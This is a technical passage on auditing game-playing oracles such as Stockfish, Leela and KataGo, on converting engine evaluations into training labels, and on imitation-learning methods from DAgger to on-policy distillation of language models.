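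Extra computation can also leave most answers unchanged and change a few drastically. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) announced a collection of analysed 9x9 Go openings with about 70% more data than the previous version. Most of the lines that had looked like draws stayed stable, but some other evaluations changed widely. Positions where the answer changes are good candidates for more search. But the new answer isn't always better, as in the Go puzzles, and an unchanged answer may be wrong both before and after the extra computation.

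Another check compares evaluations of positions that must have equal value. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied it to Leela with a search of 400 positions. For example, rotating the board doesn't change the value of a chess position without pawns or castling rights, and playing the only legal move shouldn't change a position's value either. The paper also tested Leela by swapping the two players' roles and by checking whether its evaluation stayed the same after it played its own recommended move.

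Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The table shows how often the two evaluations in a pair differed by more than a given amount. It covers 200,000 tests of rotated or reflected boards and 400,000 tests of each of the other kinds.

| Check | Difference above 0.25 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 0.2% | 0.03% |
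| Forced move | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players' roles swapped | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

If two positions have the same true value and the oracle's evaluations of them differ by d, at least one evaluation is wrong by d/2 or more. This comparison doesn't show which one. In a position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and put Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

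Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for inconsistent evaluations found up to nine times as many large inconsistencies as random sampling did. Stockfish also failed every type of check in some positions.

A program that gave every position a value of 0 would pass all of these checks, so passing them proves very little. Improvement on one check also may not carry over to others, as Fluri and colleagues found when they tested forecasts by the language model GPT-4. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, but GPT-4's missed this by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of question pairs. Instructing it to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%, but the rate of large inconsistencies between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That increase amounts to only a few of the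 104 questions, but there is no sign of a general improvement.

Auditors can also compare two oracles by examining the questions on which they disagree. Suppose both answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a position is a win. One oracle is wrong on a fraction a of the questions, the other on a fraction b, and both on a fraction c. They disagree only when exactly one is wrong, so the disagreement rate is a + b − 2c. The comparison therefore misses all the errors they share.

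If each oracle is wrong on 1% of questions and both are wrong on the same 0.8% (c = 0.8%), they disagree on only 0.4%. An auditor who assumed their errors were independent would estimate an error rate of about 0.2% for each, a fifth of the true rate.

Agreement between Stockfish and Leela is weaker evidence for this check than their very different search methods and networks suggest. The Stockfish project's notes on version 18 describe training its networks on more than 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data, so Stockfish may have learned some of Leela's errors.

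### Why average strength doesn't limit the worst case

Even an accurate audit of ordinary positions can miss a serious weakness. Suppose an oracle is always wrong about one kind of position, which makes up one in 100,000 positions in ordinary games. These errors add only 0.001 percentage points to its average error rate. But an opponent who can steer games towards such positions will beat it regularly.

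In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program specifically to defeat KataGo. It won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting they estimate to be much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The program loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by exploiting its misjudgement of certain ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed just one move before KataGo lost the group.

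Two results against human players suggest that KataGo's average strength is a poor measure of this weakness. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, when he received a two-stone handicap and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team who had studied the weakness beat a KataGo program even after giving it a nine-stone handicap, which is normally an enormous advantage.

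Other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, have the same weakness. Different teams built them, but with similar networks and training methods, so comparing their evaluations with KataGo's could miss this error.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with ring-shaped groups to its training games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the retrained program no longer lost to the original opponent. But a newly trained opponent beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. More search lowered the opponent's win rate, to 27% at 65,536 visits according to *Beyond the Board*. The developer added more positions, but another new opponent beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

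Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of retraining, in which KataGo learned to beat each new opponent before they trained the next. The final opponent still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Retraining made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more, but KataGo handled variants it had trained against much better than new ones.

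To test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness, the researchers built a Go program that used a transformer instead, the design behind most language models. At 65,536 visits, this program lost 78% of its games to an opponent adapted to it. The researchers suspect that self-play may be the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore these positions properly.

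Later work has made some progress. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that ResTNet, a network that combines transformer layers with conventional ones, resists the known opponent better than a conventional network does. But Tseng and colleagues' defences also worked against known opponents and failed against new ones. KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026, and *Transformers are here*, from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. A fair test of the weakness would need an opponent trained against the new network. KataGo's developer, David Wu, discusses ring-shaped groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

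Similar gaps can appear in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Some programs that were closely matched in direct play were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. Only one opponent was trained against each program, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

An auditor who cares about the worst case has to search for failures deliberately, with a trained opponent or an algorithm like the one Fluri and colleagues used. Any failure found this way is real, but finding none may mean the search was too weak.

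## Turning the oracle's answers into training labels

Stockfish scores a move in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn, unless it finds a forced checkmate, in which case it reports the number of moves to mate. To turn these answers into labels, whoever builds the dataset has to decide which positions to evaluate, how long to run the engine, and how much of each answer to keep. ChessBench, the dataset behind the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, shows the effect of these choices unusually well because the team trained networks on several versions of the labels.

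### From engine score to label

ChessBench's 10 million games date from February 2023 and contain about 530 million different positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each position and another 50 milliseconds on each legal move. With about 29 legal moves per position, this produced 15.3 billion action-values. Most of these values are low because most legal moves are bad.

The team did not clear Stockfish's memory while it evaluated the moves in a position, so the engine could reuse its earlier work. This made the evaluations less accurate for the moves it evaluated first, which introduced a small systematic error into the labels.

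A score of c centipawns becomes a win percentage through this formula:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

If Stockfish scores a move at +100, the exponent is −0.368, e^(−0.368) is about 0.692, and 100/1.692 gives 59.1%. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of +1000 gives 97.5%.

The formula comes from Lichess, which based it on games between players rated about 2300. It gives the same centipawn loss more weight in a close position than in one that is already nearly won. Losing 300 centipawns from an equal position lowers the win probability by 25 percentage points, but dropping from +1300 to +1000 lowers it by less than 2.

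The resulting percentage is poorly calibrated as a probability of winning. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, a score of +100 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong copy of the engine, and a score of 0 means an almost certain draw. The formula turns these scores into 59.1% and 50%. But a higher score always gives a higher percentage, so this doesn't change which move looks best.

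The team then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right one. The 59.1% move belongs in the 76th bin, which runs from 58.6% to 59.4%. The network gives every bin a probability, and the policy estimates the action-value by averaging the bins' values, weighted by those probabilities.

If only the 76th bin were correct, training would penalise a guess in the 77th as heavily as a guess in the first. The training target therefore spreads each label over neighbouring bins, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of three-quarters of a bin. For the 59.1% move, the 76th bin gets 49% of the weight, the 77th gets 28% and the 75th gets 18%. If q(z) is the weight of bin z and P(z) is the network's probability for it, the loss for one label is

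−Σ q(z) log P(z),

summed over all the bins. Training reduces this loss, which is smallest when the network's probabilities match the weights.

These details mattered little in tests with a small network of 9 million parameters. The network solved 82.0% of puzzles when trained with the smoothed target, 80.6% without smoothing, and 80.8% when it predicted the percentage directly. Varying the number of bins from 16 to 256 changed the result by at most 1.4 points. Each test had 1,000 puzzles, so the standard error of each figure is about 1.2 points.

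### Action-values, state-values and best moves

The team also compared different kinds of label:

- An *action-value* label is the oracle's Q(s, a) as a win percentage, and the policy plays the move with the highest prediction.
- A *state-value* label, V(s), is the win percentage for the player to move in state s. The policy predicts V(s′) for every position s′ that it can reach in one move, and picks the position with the lowest value, because the opponent moves next.
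- A *best-move* label, a*, is the move with the highest action-value. This is behavioural cloning. The loss is −log P(a* | s), where P(a* | s) is the probability that the network gives to the oracle's move, and the policy plays the move it considers most probable.

The best-move label discards the most information. Suppose two moves are worth 59% and 58%, and the rest are worth 10%. The label records only the first move, so training treats the second as no better than the 10% moves. When several moves tie for the highest value, the label is an arbitrary choice among them.

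For the comparison, the team trained the small network on labels from 1 million games. A puzzle counted as solved only if the policy found every move of the solution.

| Label | Number of labels | Puzzles solved | Oracle-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 1.6 billion | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| State-value | 55 million | 77.5% | 58.5% |
| Best move | 55 million | 65.7% | 56.7% |

The best-move policy matched the oracle's choice almost as often as the state-value policy did, but it solved far fewer puzzles. This may be because a best-move label doesn't show how much worse the other moves are, so training puts no extra weight on positions where only one move works. Puzzles consist mostly of such positions.

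The table doesn't show that an action-value is a better label than a state-value, because the action-value network had about 29 times as many labels. The team therefore trained all three networks again on 40 million labels each, and had the resulting policies play one another. These are their ratings relative to the best-move policy, with margins of error between 22 and 31 points:

| Label | Labels from the same games | Same number of labels |
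|---|---|---|
| Action-value | +492 | +252 |
| State-value | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of labels, the advantage of action-values over state-values disappeared, so it had come from having more labels. The best-move policy was still about 250 Elo points behind, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to score about 81% of the points. The number of labels can't explain that gap, and Ruoss and colleagues attribute it to the information that best-move labels leave out. They suspect that training on the oracle's full distribution over moves would largely close it, but they did not test this.

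An action-value and a state-value each took 50 milliseconds of engine time, so state-values are just as good a choice when positions are plentiful and engine time is scarce. When positions are scarce, evaluating every legal action yields more labels from each position. The best-move labels in ChessBench took the most engine time per label, because the team found each best move by comparing the values of all the legal moves.

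Best-move labels did have the advantage of teaching the network to make legal moves. Stockfish gives no value for illegal moves, so the action-value network never learned to avoid them. When the team let it choose from all 1,968 moves that the notation allows, it picked a legal move in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions, compared with 99.5% for the best-move network. In actual play, a separate program lists the legal moves, but not every task has such a program.

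Sometimes the chosen move is the only label available. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) trained chess networks on the games of individual grandmasters to imitate their styles. A game record shows what the player chose, but not how good the alternatives were or whether the choice was a mistake.

### What the student lost

For their main result, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters on all 15.3 billion action-values. The table compares this student with its oracle.

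| Measure | Oracle (Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move) | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament rating | 2711 | 2299 |
| Lichess rating against bots | 2713 | 2299 |
| Lichess rating against humans | Not measured | 2895 |
| Puzzles solved | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| Average time per position | 1,525 ms | 57 ms |

The student had not simply memorised the puzzles, since only 1.33% of their starting positions appear in the training data. It was also about 27 times faster than the oracle, which makes it a candidate for scoring another model's moves during training. But a gap of 412 rating points means that the student could expect only about 9% of the points in a match against its oracle. (The two ratings of 2299 are really one measurement, because the team used the student's rating against bots to set the scale for the tournament.)

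Ruoss and colleagues never rated the oracle against humans, so the student's rating of 2895 against humans doesn't mean that it overtook the oracle. They offer three explanations for the student's much lower rating against bots. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the student more chances to go wrong. Humans and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two ratings may not be on the same scale. The student also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely.

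Strong human players who reviewed the games found evidence for the last explanation. They described the student's style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices, and traced most of its losses against bots to a single tactical blunder in each game. In one game, the student gave up a piece to expose the opponent's king. Stockfish evaluated the sacrifice as unsound, but the human opponent failed to exploit it and blundered six moves later. The team did not measure how much each explanation contributes. The two Lichess ratings are based on only 174 games against humans and 228 against bots.

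In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) object to calling such networks "grandmaster" level. They note that online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

### When every forced mate has the same label

Stockfish gives no centipawn score when it finds a forced mate, so Ruoss and colleagues labelled all such moves 100%, however long the mate would take. The top bin also contained every move with a score above about +1316 centipawns. The labels therefore identified winning moves but not the ones that would finish the game soonest.

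In one game against a human, the 9-million-parameter network had a knight check that forced mate in three moves, and another that forced mate in five. Both belonged in the top bin, and the network played the slower one. That move still wins, but the network has no memory of its earlier moves and may switch to a different winning plan on the next turn. The longer this continues, the greater the risk of a blunder or of a draw by repetition, which the network can't predict because its input leaves out the earlier positions.

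To remedy this, the team brought back the oracle, Stockfish. If the student's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, Stockfish chose among them. The student's Lichess ratings therefore partly reflect the oracle's help in finishing won games.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, solved the problem by adding a best-move label. Their network, MAV, estimates the values of all the legal moves in a single pass and then predicts which move the engine would choose. The best-move label was the weakest on its own, but here it can distinguish between moves that share a value of 100%, which lets MAV finish won games without an engine.

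The problem returned in another version of MAV, which the same team had trained to write out a search before choosing a move. The search examples did not include the quickest wins, and the network sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions. For those experiments, the team ended each game once one side was at least 12 pawns ahead.

Another solution is to label the length of the win separately. Haque and colleagues describe an extra output in Leela that predicts how many half-moves remain in the game.

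A designer could also include the distance in the value, as the Connect Four solver does. Stockfish does something similar when it can force a position that a tablebase lists as won. The score is 199.50 pawns if that position is 50 half-moves away and 199.90 if it is 10 away. But the Lichess formula converts both scores to 100%, so the designer would have to add the distance after the conversion and reserve separate bins for it.

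### More labels or stronger labels

The ChessBench team could have given Stockfish half a second per move and labelled 1 million games instead of 10 million, using roughly the same engine time as the action-values took.

They tested the value of stronger labels by annotating 1 million games at four time limits and training the small network on each set.

| Stockfish's time per move | Puzzles solved |
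|---|---|
| 50 ms | 84.0% |
| 100 ms | 85.4% |
| 200 ms | 84.3% |
| 500 ms | 83.3% |

Ten times as much engine time brought no clear improvement. By contrast, a network of the same size solved 88.9% of puzzles after training on 10 million games with 50-millisecond labels. This favours more labels, but the comparison isn't well controlled, because the second network also processed eight times as many training examples and was tested on a larger set of puzzles.

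Stronger labels didn't help, probably because the small network couldn't reproduce even the weaker ones. It chose the oracle's best move only about 62% of the time, so its errors probably outweighed any improvement in the labels. A more capable network might benefit from stronger labels, but the team did not repeat the test with their largest network.

Puzzle accuracy can also be a misleading measure of playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained a strong chess network further on puzzles alone, which raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating by about 260 points. Ruoss and colleagues found that puzzle accuracy generally tracked playing strength in their networks, none of which were trained specifically on puzzles. They did not report ratings for the different time limits, however, so they could have missed a difference in play.

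The choice of positions had a much larger effect than the time limit. Popular openings occur in many games, so the team removed duplicates and sampled every remaining position equally often. When they instead sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of positions under equal sampling.

More labels of the same kind may not help with positions outside the dataset's range. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, the 9-million-parameter network was rated 1539 against bots, compared with 2054 in standard chess. Schultz and colleagues included Chess960 positions in MAV's training data. MAV was level with the largest ChessBench network in standard chess but about 70 points ahead in Chess960. The Chess960 training data is a plausible explanation, although MAV was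 also ten times larger.

### Chess networks without search since 2024

Networks developed after ChessBench (2024) play better without search and use far less computation. Some researchers still use Stockfish as the oracle. For example, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses version 17. But the strongest of these later networks learned from Leela's search.

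Leela's search divides its simulations among the possible moves, and a move's share of them can serve as its label. If 70% of the simulations go to one move and 20% to another, the student learns to give those moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. Ruoss and colleagues expected a full distribution over moves like this one to work better as a label than the best move alone. The student also learns to predict the result of the game.

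*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) used such labels to train Chessformer, a transformer designed to account for how the squares of a chessboard relate to one another. The model reached a rating of 2347 with about a thirtieth as much computation per move as the largest ChessBench network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with a new version. The table gives ratings from the 2026 paper's tournament, with margins of error of 36 or 37 points.

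| Network | How it chooses a move | Rating | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench, 270 million parameters | Highest action-value | 2299 | 427 billion |
| Chessformer, 191 million parameters | Most probable move | 2374 | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, 191 million parameters | Best predicted result after each legal move | 2466 | 152 billion |

The labels are only one of several differences between these networks. In the same tournament, an older Leela network of similar size but with a convolutional design reached only 2096 when it played its most probable move, which suggests that Chessformer's design matters a great deal. The 2024 Chessformer also had far more data, with 500 million games of about 200 positions each, or roughly 100 billion positions, compared with 530 million positions in ChessBench.

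Monroe and colleagues suggest that an oracle's strength matters far more than the type of network behind its search. In early experiments, students reached almost the same strength whether the training games came from convolutional networks or Chessformers. This supports the idea that network type matters little, but it doesn't test the effect of oracle strength. The only direct test of oracle strength in ChessBench found no clear effect.

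Chessformer still has trouble with long calculations. Miłosz and colleagues tested it without search on forced mates, and it solved 99.9% of mates in one, 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five.

They also argue that Leela's search produces imperfect labels for a student that has to play without search. The way simulations are divided among moves reflects how the search explored the position, and the most-explored move isn't necessarily best for a player who can't calculate further. They therefore had Chessformer play against itself without search and used reinforcement learning to favour moves that improved its chances. A penalty discouraged it from abandoning moves that the original network had rated highly.

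After about 2,000 training steps, the highest-rated version had gained 16.6 ± 8.3 rating points. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.7%. Miłosz and colleagues caution that this version was the best of many, so luck probably accounts for part of its gain.

Most of the puzzles that the network newly solved had been near misses. In 71% of its failures, the original network had ranked the correct move second. But the extra training recovered no solutions that the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

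## Asking the oracle about states the learner reaches

ChessBench's labels cover positions from human games, collected before training began. But once a policy starts acting, its own choices determine which states it reaches, and these may be unlike anything in the training data. The problem is worst when all the training states come from the oracle's own performance, because a good oracle rarely reaches bad states and so rarely demonstrates how to recover from them.

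In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, using laps that a human expert had driven. The track floats in space, so a kart that drifts too far falls off. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the oracle was a planning algorithm that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The program that imitated it often got stuck right next to an obstacle, where the oracle had never been.

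### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of the learner's policy π, and J(π*) that of the oracle π*. Let ε be the learner's error rate, the average probability that it picks a different action from the oracle in the states that the oracle visits. Behavioural cloning then has this guarantee:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

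With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.01 = 100. No policy can have a total cost above 100 in 100 steps, so the bound is uninformative even though the learner agrees with the oracle 99% of the time.

The T² comes from multiplying the average number of mistakes by the cost each can add. Over T steps in the oracle's states, the learner makes Tε mistakes on average, which is one here. That mistake may take it to unfamiliar states, where nothing limits its error rate, so it could go wrong at every remaining step and add a cost of up to T.

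Some tasks do behave this way. For example, a learner might have to write the same symbol, 0 or 1, 100 times by copying the previous symbol, and copy incorrectly 1% of the time. If it always saw the correct previous symbol, it would write one wrong symbol on average. When it reads its own output instead, a mistake makes every following symbol wrong until another mistake switches them back. A formula by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues quote, gives about 29 wrong symbols on average.

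*Projected Distillation* (2026) points out, however, that the quadratic term shrinks with the learner's error rate, so a learner that imitates perfectly has no compounding. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that task length strongly affected the performance of behavioural cloning, whereas an earlier study of similar tasks had found little effect when the learner's network could represent the oracle's policy. Together, these results suggest that compounding may be caused mainly by the learner's inability to match its oracle, rather than by a shortage of training data. If so, more labels of the same kind won't solve the problem for a small network.

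### DAgger

The solution that Ross and colleagues proposed is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, which collects labels in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Let the oracle perform the task, record its states and actions, and train a first policy on them.
2. Let the current policy perform the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the oracle which action it would take in each of those states.
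4. Add these labels to all the earlier ones, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In step 2, the oracle can take some of the actions itself. This helps in early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise spend much of its time in states that a better one never reaches.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never after 15. A policy trained by an earlier iterative method with the same number of laps still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger's policy got stuck at obstacles in early rounds, the oracle labeled those states, and the policy learned to get past them.

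The guarantee for this approach measures ε in the states that the learner itself reaches. It also needs a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the oracle takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 2, the extra cost is at most 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2, compared with 100 for behavioural cloning.

To see why, suppose the learner controls the first few steps and the oracle controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step adds at most uε on average, because the learner disagrees with the oracle with probability ε and a disagreement adds at most u. Giving the learner all T steps therefore adds at most uTε.

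Comparing 100 with 2 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage because the two bounds use different error rates. A 1% error rate is probably harder to achieve in the varied states the learner reaches than in the less varied states the oracle reaches. The value of u also depends on the task. It is small if the oracle can recover from a mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if a mistake is irreversible, which makes the bound T²ε again.

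DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant to the bound and applies to at least one of the policies trained along the way, not necessarily the last. The guarantee may require on the order of uT rounds, or about 200 in the example, although DAgger needed only 15 for the kart. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

Chess engines and solvers are well suited to DAgger because they can label any legal position, including the strange ones that a weak player gets into. (Kong and colleagues did something similar when they added a solver's best moves to self-play.)

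### What a mistake costs

DAgger counts disagreements with the oracle, but some disagreements matter far more than others. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of learning to drive along the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate. A learner that only tries to agree with the expert may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

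Suppose the drive takes 100 steps. One policy stays on the road but steers slightly differently from the expert at five of them. Another drives off the cliff at step 10 and agrees with the expert at every other step. The first policy disagrees with the expert on 5% of steps, and the second on only 1%. But if each small difference in steering costs 0.01 and every step from the fall onwards costs 1, the first policy's total cost is 0.05 and the second's is 91.

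Ross and Bagnell therefore changed what DAgger collects from the oracle. In their method, *AggreVaTe*, the current policy performs the task up to a random step and then tries some action. The oracle finishes the task, and the total cost from that action onwards becomes the label. The next policy learns from all the labels so far to choose low-cost actions. This label is an action-value, measured in costs instead of rewards. In the cliff example, driving over the edge would get a very high cost, because even the expert can't save the car afterwards.

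With enough rounds, AggreVaTe guarantees that the extra cost is at most Tε′. Here ε′ is the average amount by which the actions of the best policy the learner could represent cost more than the lowest-cost actions, in the states that came up during training. The bound does not include u because ε′ already accounts for how serious each mistake is.

These labels can take many attempts to collect, since each attempt evaluates only one action in one state. An engine that scores every legal move, as Stockfish did for ChessBench, gives the same kind of information without playing the game out. To follow AggreVaTe fully, the ChessBench team would have had to let the student play and score the moves in the positions it reached.

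The costs are also calculated as if the oracle will finish the task, which can mislead a weaker learner. Ross and Bagnell describe two roads to the same destination, a short one between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. If the oracle can handle the short road, that road has the lower cost. A learner that can't drive it will learn to choose it anyway and eventually fall, even though it could have managed the safe road. A chess engine could mislead a student in the same way by giving the highest score to a sacrifice that works only if a long series of precise moves follows.

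An earlier method, SEARN, can avoid this problem by having the learner, rather than the oracle, finish the task. The labels then reflect what the learner can do, but Ross and Bagnell note that collecting them can be impractical.

### Doing better than the oracle

A learner trained on costs can also do better than an imperfect oracle. Suppose the oracle's usual action leads to a total cost of 10, while another action, after which the oracle takes over, leads to a total cost of 8. Behavioural cloning copies the first action, but a learner that minimises cost picks the second. If it finds such improvements in many states, it outperforms the oracle.

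*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) adapted AggreVaTe to neural networks and tested it on four simulated control tasks. The oracles were imperfect policies trained earlier with reinforcement learning. The learner beat its oracle by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart, 13.7% at walking on two legs, and 5.8% at swinging up a jointed arm. It fell short only at hopping on one leg, where it reached 97% of the oracle's performance.

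The walking result fits the explanation above, because the team measured the costs by letting the oracle finish the task. The explanation fits the pole and arm tasks less well. Their action-values came from a type of network that normally takes the action with the highest value, so a learner that copied those values perfectly should only reproduce the network's behaviour. Part of the gain may come from the team scoring the learner by the best policy found so far.

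If a chess engine already plays its own highest-rated move, a student trained on its scores can't improve on it in this way. The student could outperform the engine only if its own errors happened to cancel some of the engine's.

Sun and colleagues also show why a good oracle can greatly reduce exploration. In a tree of left-or-right choices with 512 endpoints, a learner without an oracle has to try the endpoints, repeatedly if their costs vary by chance. If an optimal oracle gives the exact cost of going left and of going right, each comparison rules out half of the remaining endpoints, so nine comparisons find the best one.

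### On-policy distillation

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, called the *prefix*, and its action is the next token. The usual way to distil a large model (the teacher) into a small one (the student) is to train the student on text that the teacher wrote. This is essentially behavioural cloning, and an early mistake can put the student in a context unlike any in the teacher's text.

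In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and a fixed teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which names DAgger as an inspiration, compares this to a chess teacher who grades each of the student's own moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning is more like playing without a coach and finding out only who won.

Let π(xₜ | prefix) be the student's probability for its token xₜ, and π*(xₜ | prefix) the teacher's. Training minimises the sum

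Σ [log π(xₜ | prefix) − log π*(xₜ | prefix)]

over all the tokens, averaged over texts that the student writes. This average is the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, that token contributes ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.3, which is a penalty. If the teacher gives it 80%, the contribution is ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47, which is a reward. The teacher doesn't have to write anything, and it can score a whole text in a single pass.

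Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, point out that this method combines two separate choices, which model writes the text and which direction of KL divergence is used to compare the student with the teacher. The forward divergence penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher rates as likely. The reverse divergence penalises it for producing tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely, so the student can concentrate on a few of the teacher's high-probability tokens.

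| | Teacher writes the text | Student writes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Ordinary distillation | DAgger-style training |
| Reverse KL | Similar to reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset | On-policy distillation |

They tested all four combinations on mathematics problems, with a student of 0.6 billion parameters and teachers of 4 and 8 billion. Training on the student's text raised accuracy by an average of 1.80 points over training on the teacher's. The gain was 3.55 points when the training texts ran up to 4,096 tokens. A larger gain on longer texts is what we'd expect if mistakes compound as a text goes on.

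Reverse KL gave higher accuracy than forward KL, by 2.45 points on average, but made the student's answers less varied, which can be a disadvantage if reinforcement learning follows. In one comparison, further training lowered a reverse-KL student's accuracy from about 45% to 36% and raised a forward-KL student's from about 40% to 45%.

On-policy distillation can use much less computation than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of the Qwen3 models, who started with a model that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

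In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab improved a model from 60% to 70% on the same test. It estimates that reaching 70% by training on more of a teacher's text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether that text already existed. The lab extrapolated this estimate from smaller runs and didn't test it directly.

Several leading developers had adopted the method by mid-2026, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). Many of them train separate copies of a model by reinforcement learning, for example one for mathematics and one for programming, and then use the method to distil them all into a single student. The teachers are usually the same size as the student and are useful because each is better in its own field. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers.

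*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version whose loss is a weighted sum of the student's reverse KL divergences from the different specialists. The loss compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, not just the one the student wrote, because this makes training more stable. The extra computation may not always be necessary. In an experiment with much smaller models, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that scoring only the student's token worked about as well as comparing up to 64 likely tokens (*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*).

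### When a strong teacher gives poor guidance

A teacher with better test scores doesn't always produce a better student. Li and colleagues trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters using two teachers. With a teacher of the same size that had gone through further reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. A teacher with 7 billion parameters and slightly higher scores brought no improvement.

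Li and colleagues then used that smaller teacher as the student and the 7-billion-parameter model as its teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, although its new teacher scored slightly higher. They conclude that the teacher needs to reason in a similar way to the student and have something new to teach. When the two reason differently, they recommend first training the student on some of the teacher's text, which improved the results in their test.

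A teacher can also score wrong answers better than correct ones. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (April 2026) had students write 16 answers to each question and compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The table shows how often the incorrect answer had the lower distillation loss, meaning the teacher's scores favoured it. The Qwen3 student had 1.7 billion parameters and the Gemma 3 student had 4 billion.

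| Questions | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (knowledge) | 59.7% | 61.5% | 65.6% | 37.8% | 37.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 47.6% | 47.1% | 50.4% | 27.8% | 27.5% |
| Mathematics, two sets | 36–39% | 36–39% | 35–38% | 23–27% | 22–26% |

On SuperGPQA, all three Qwen3 teachers favoured the wrong answer more than half the time, and the largest did so most often. The Gemma teachers stayed below 40% throughout, so the problem is specific to certain teachers and tasks.

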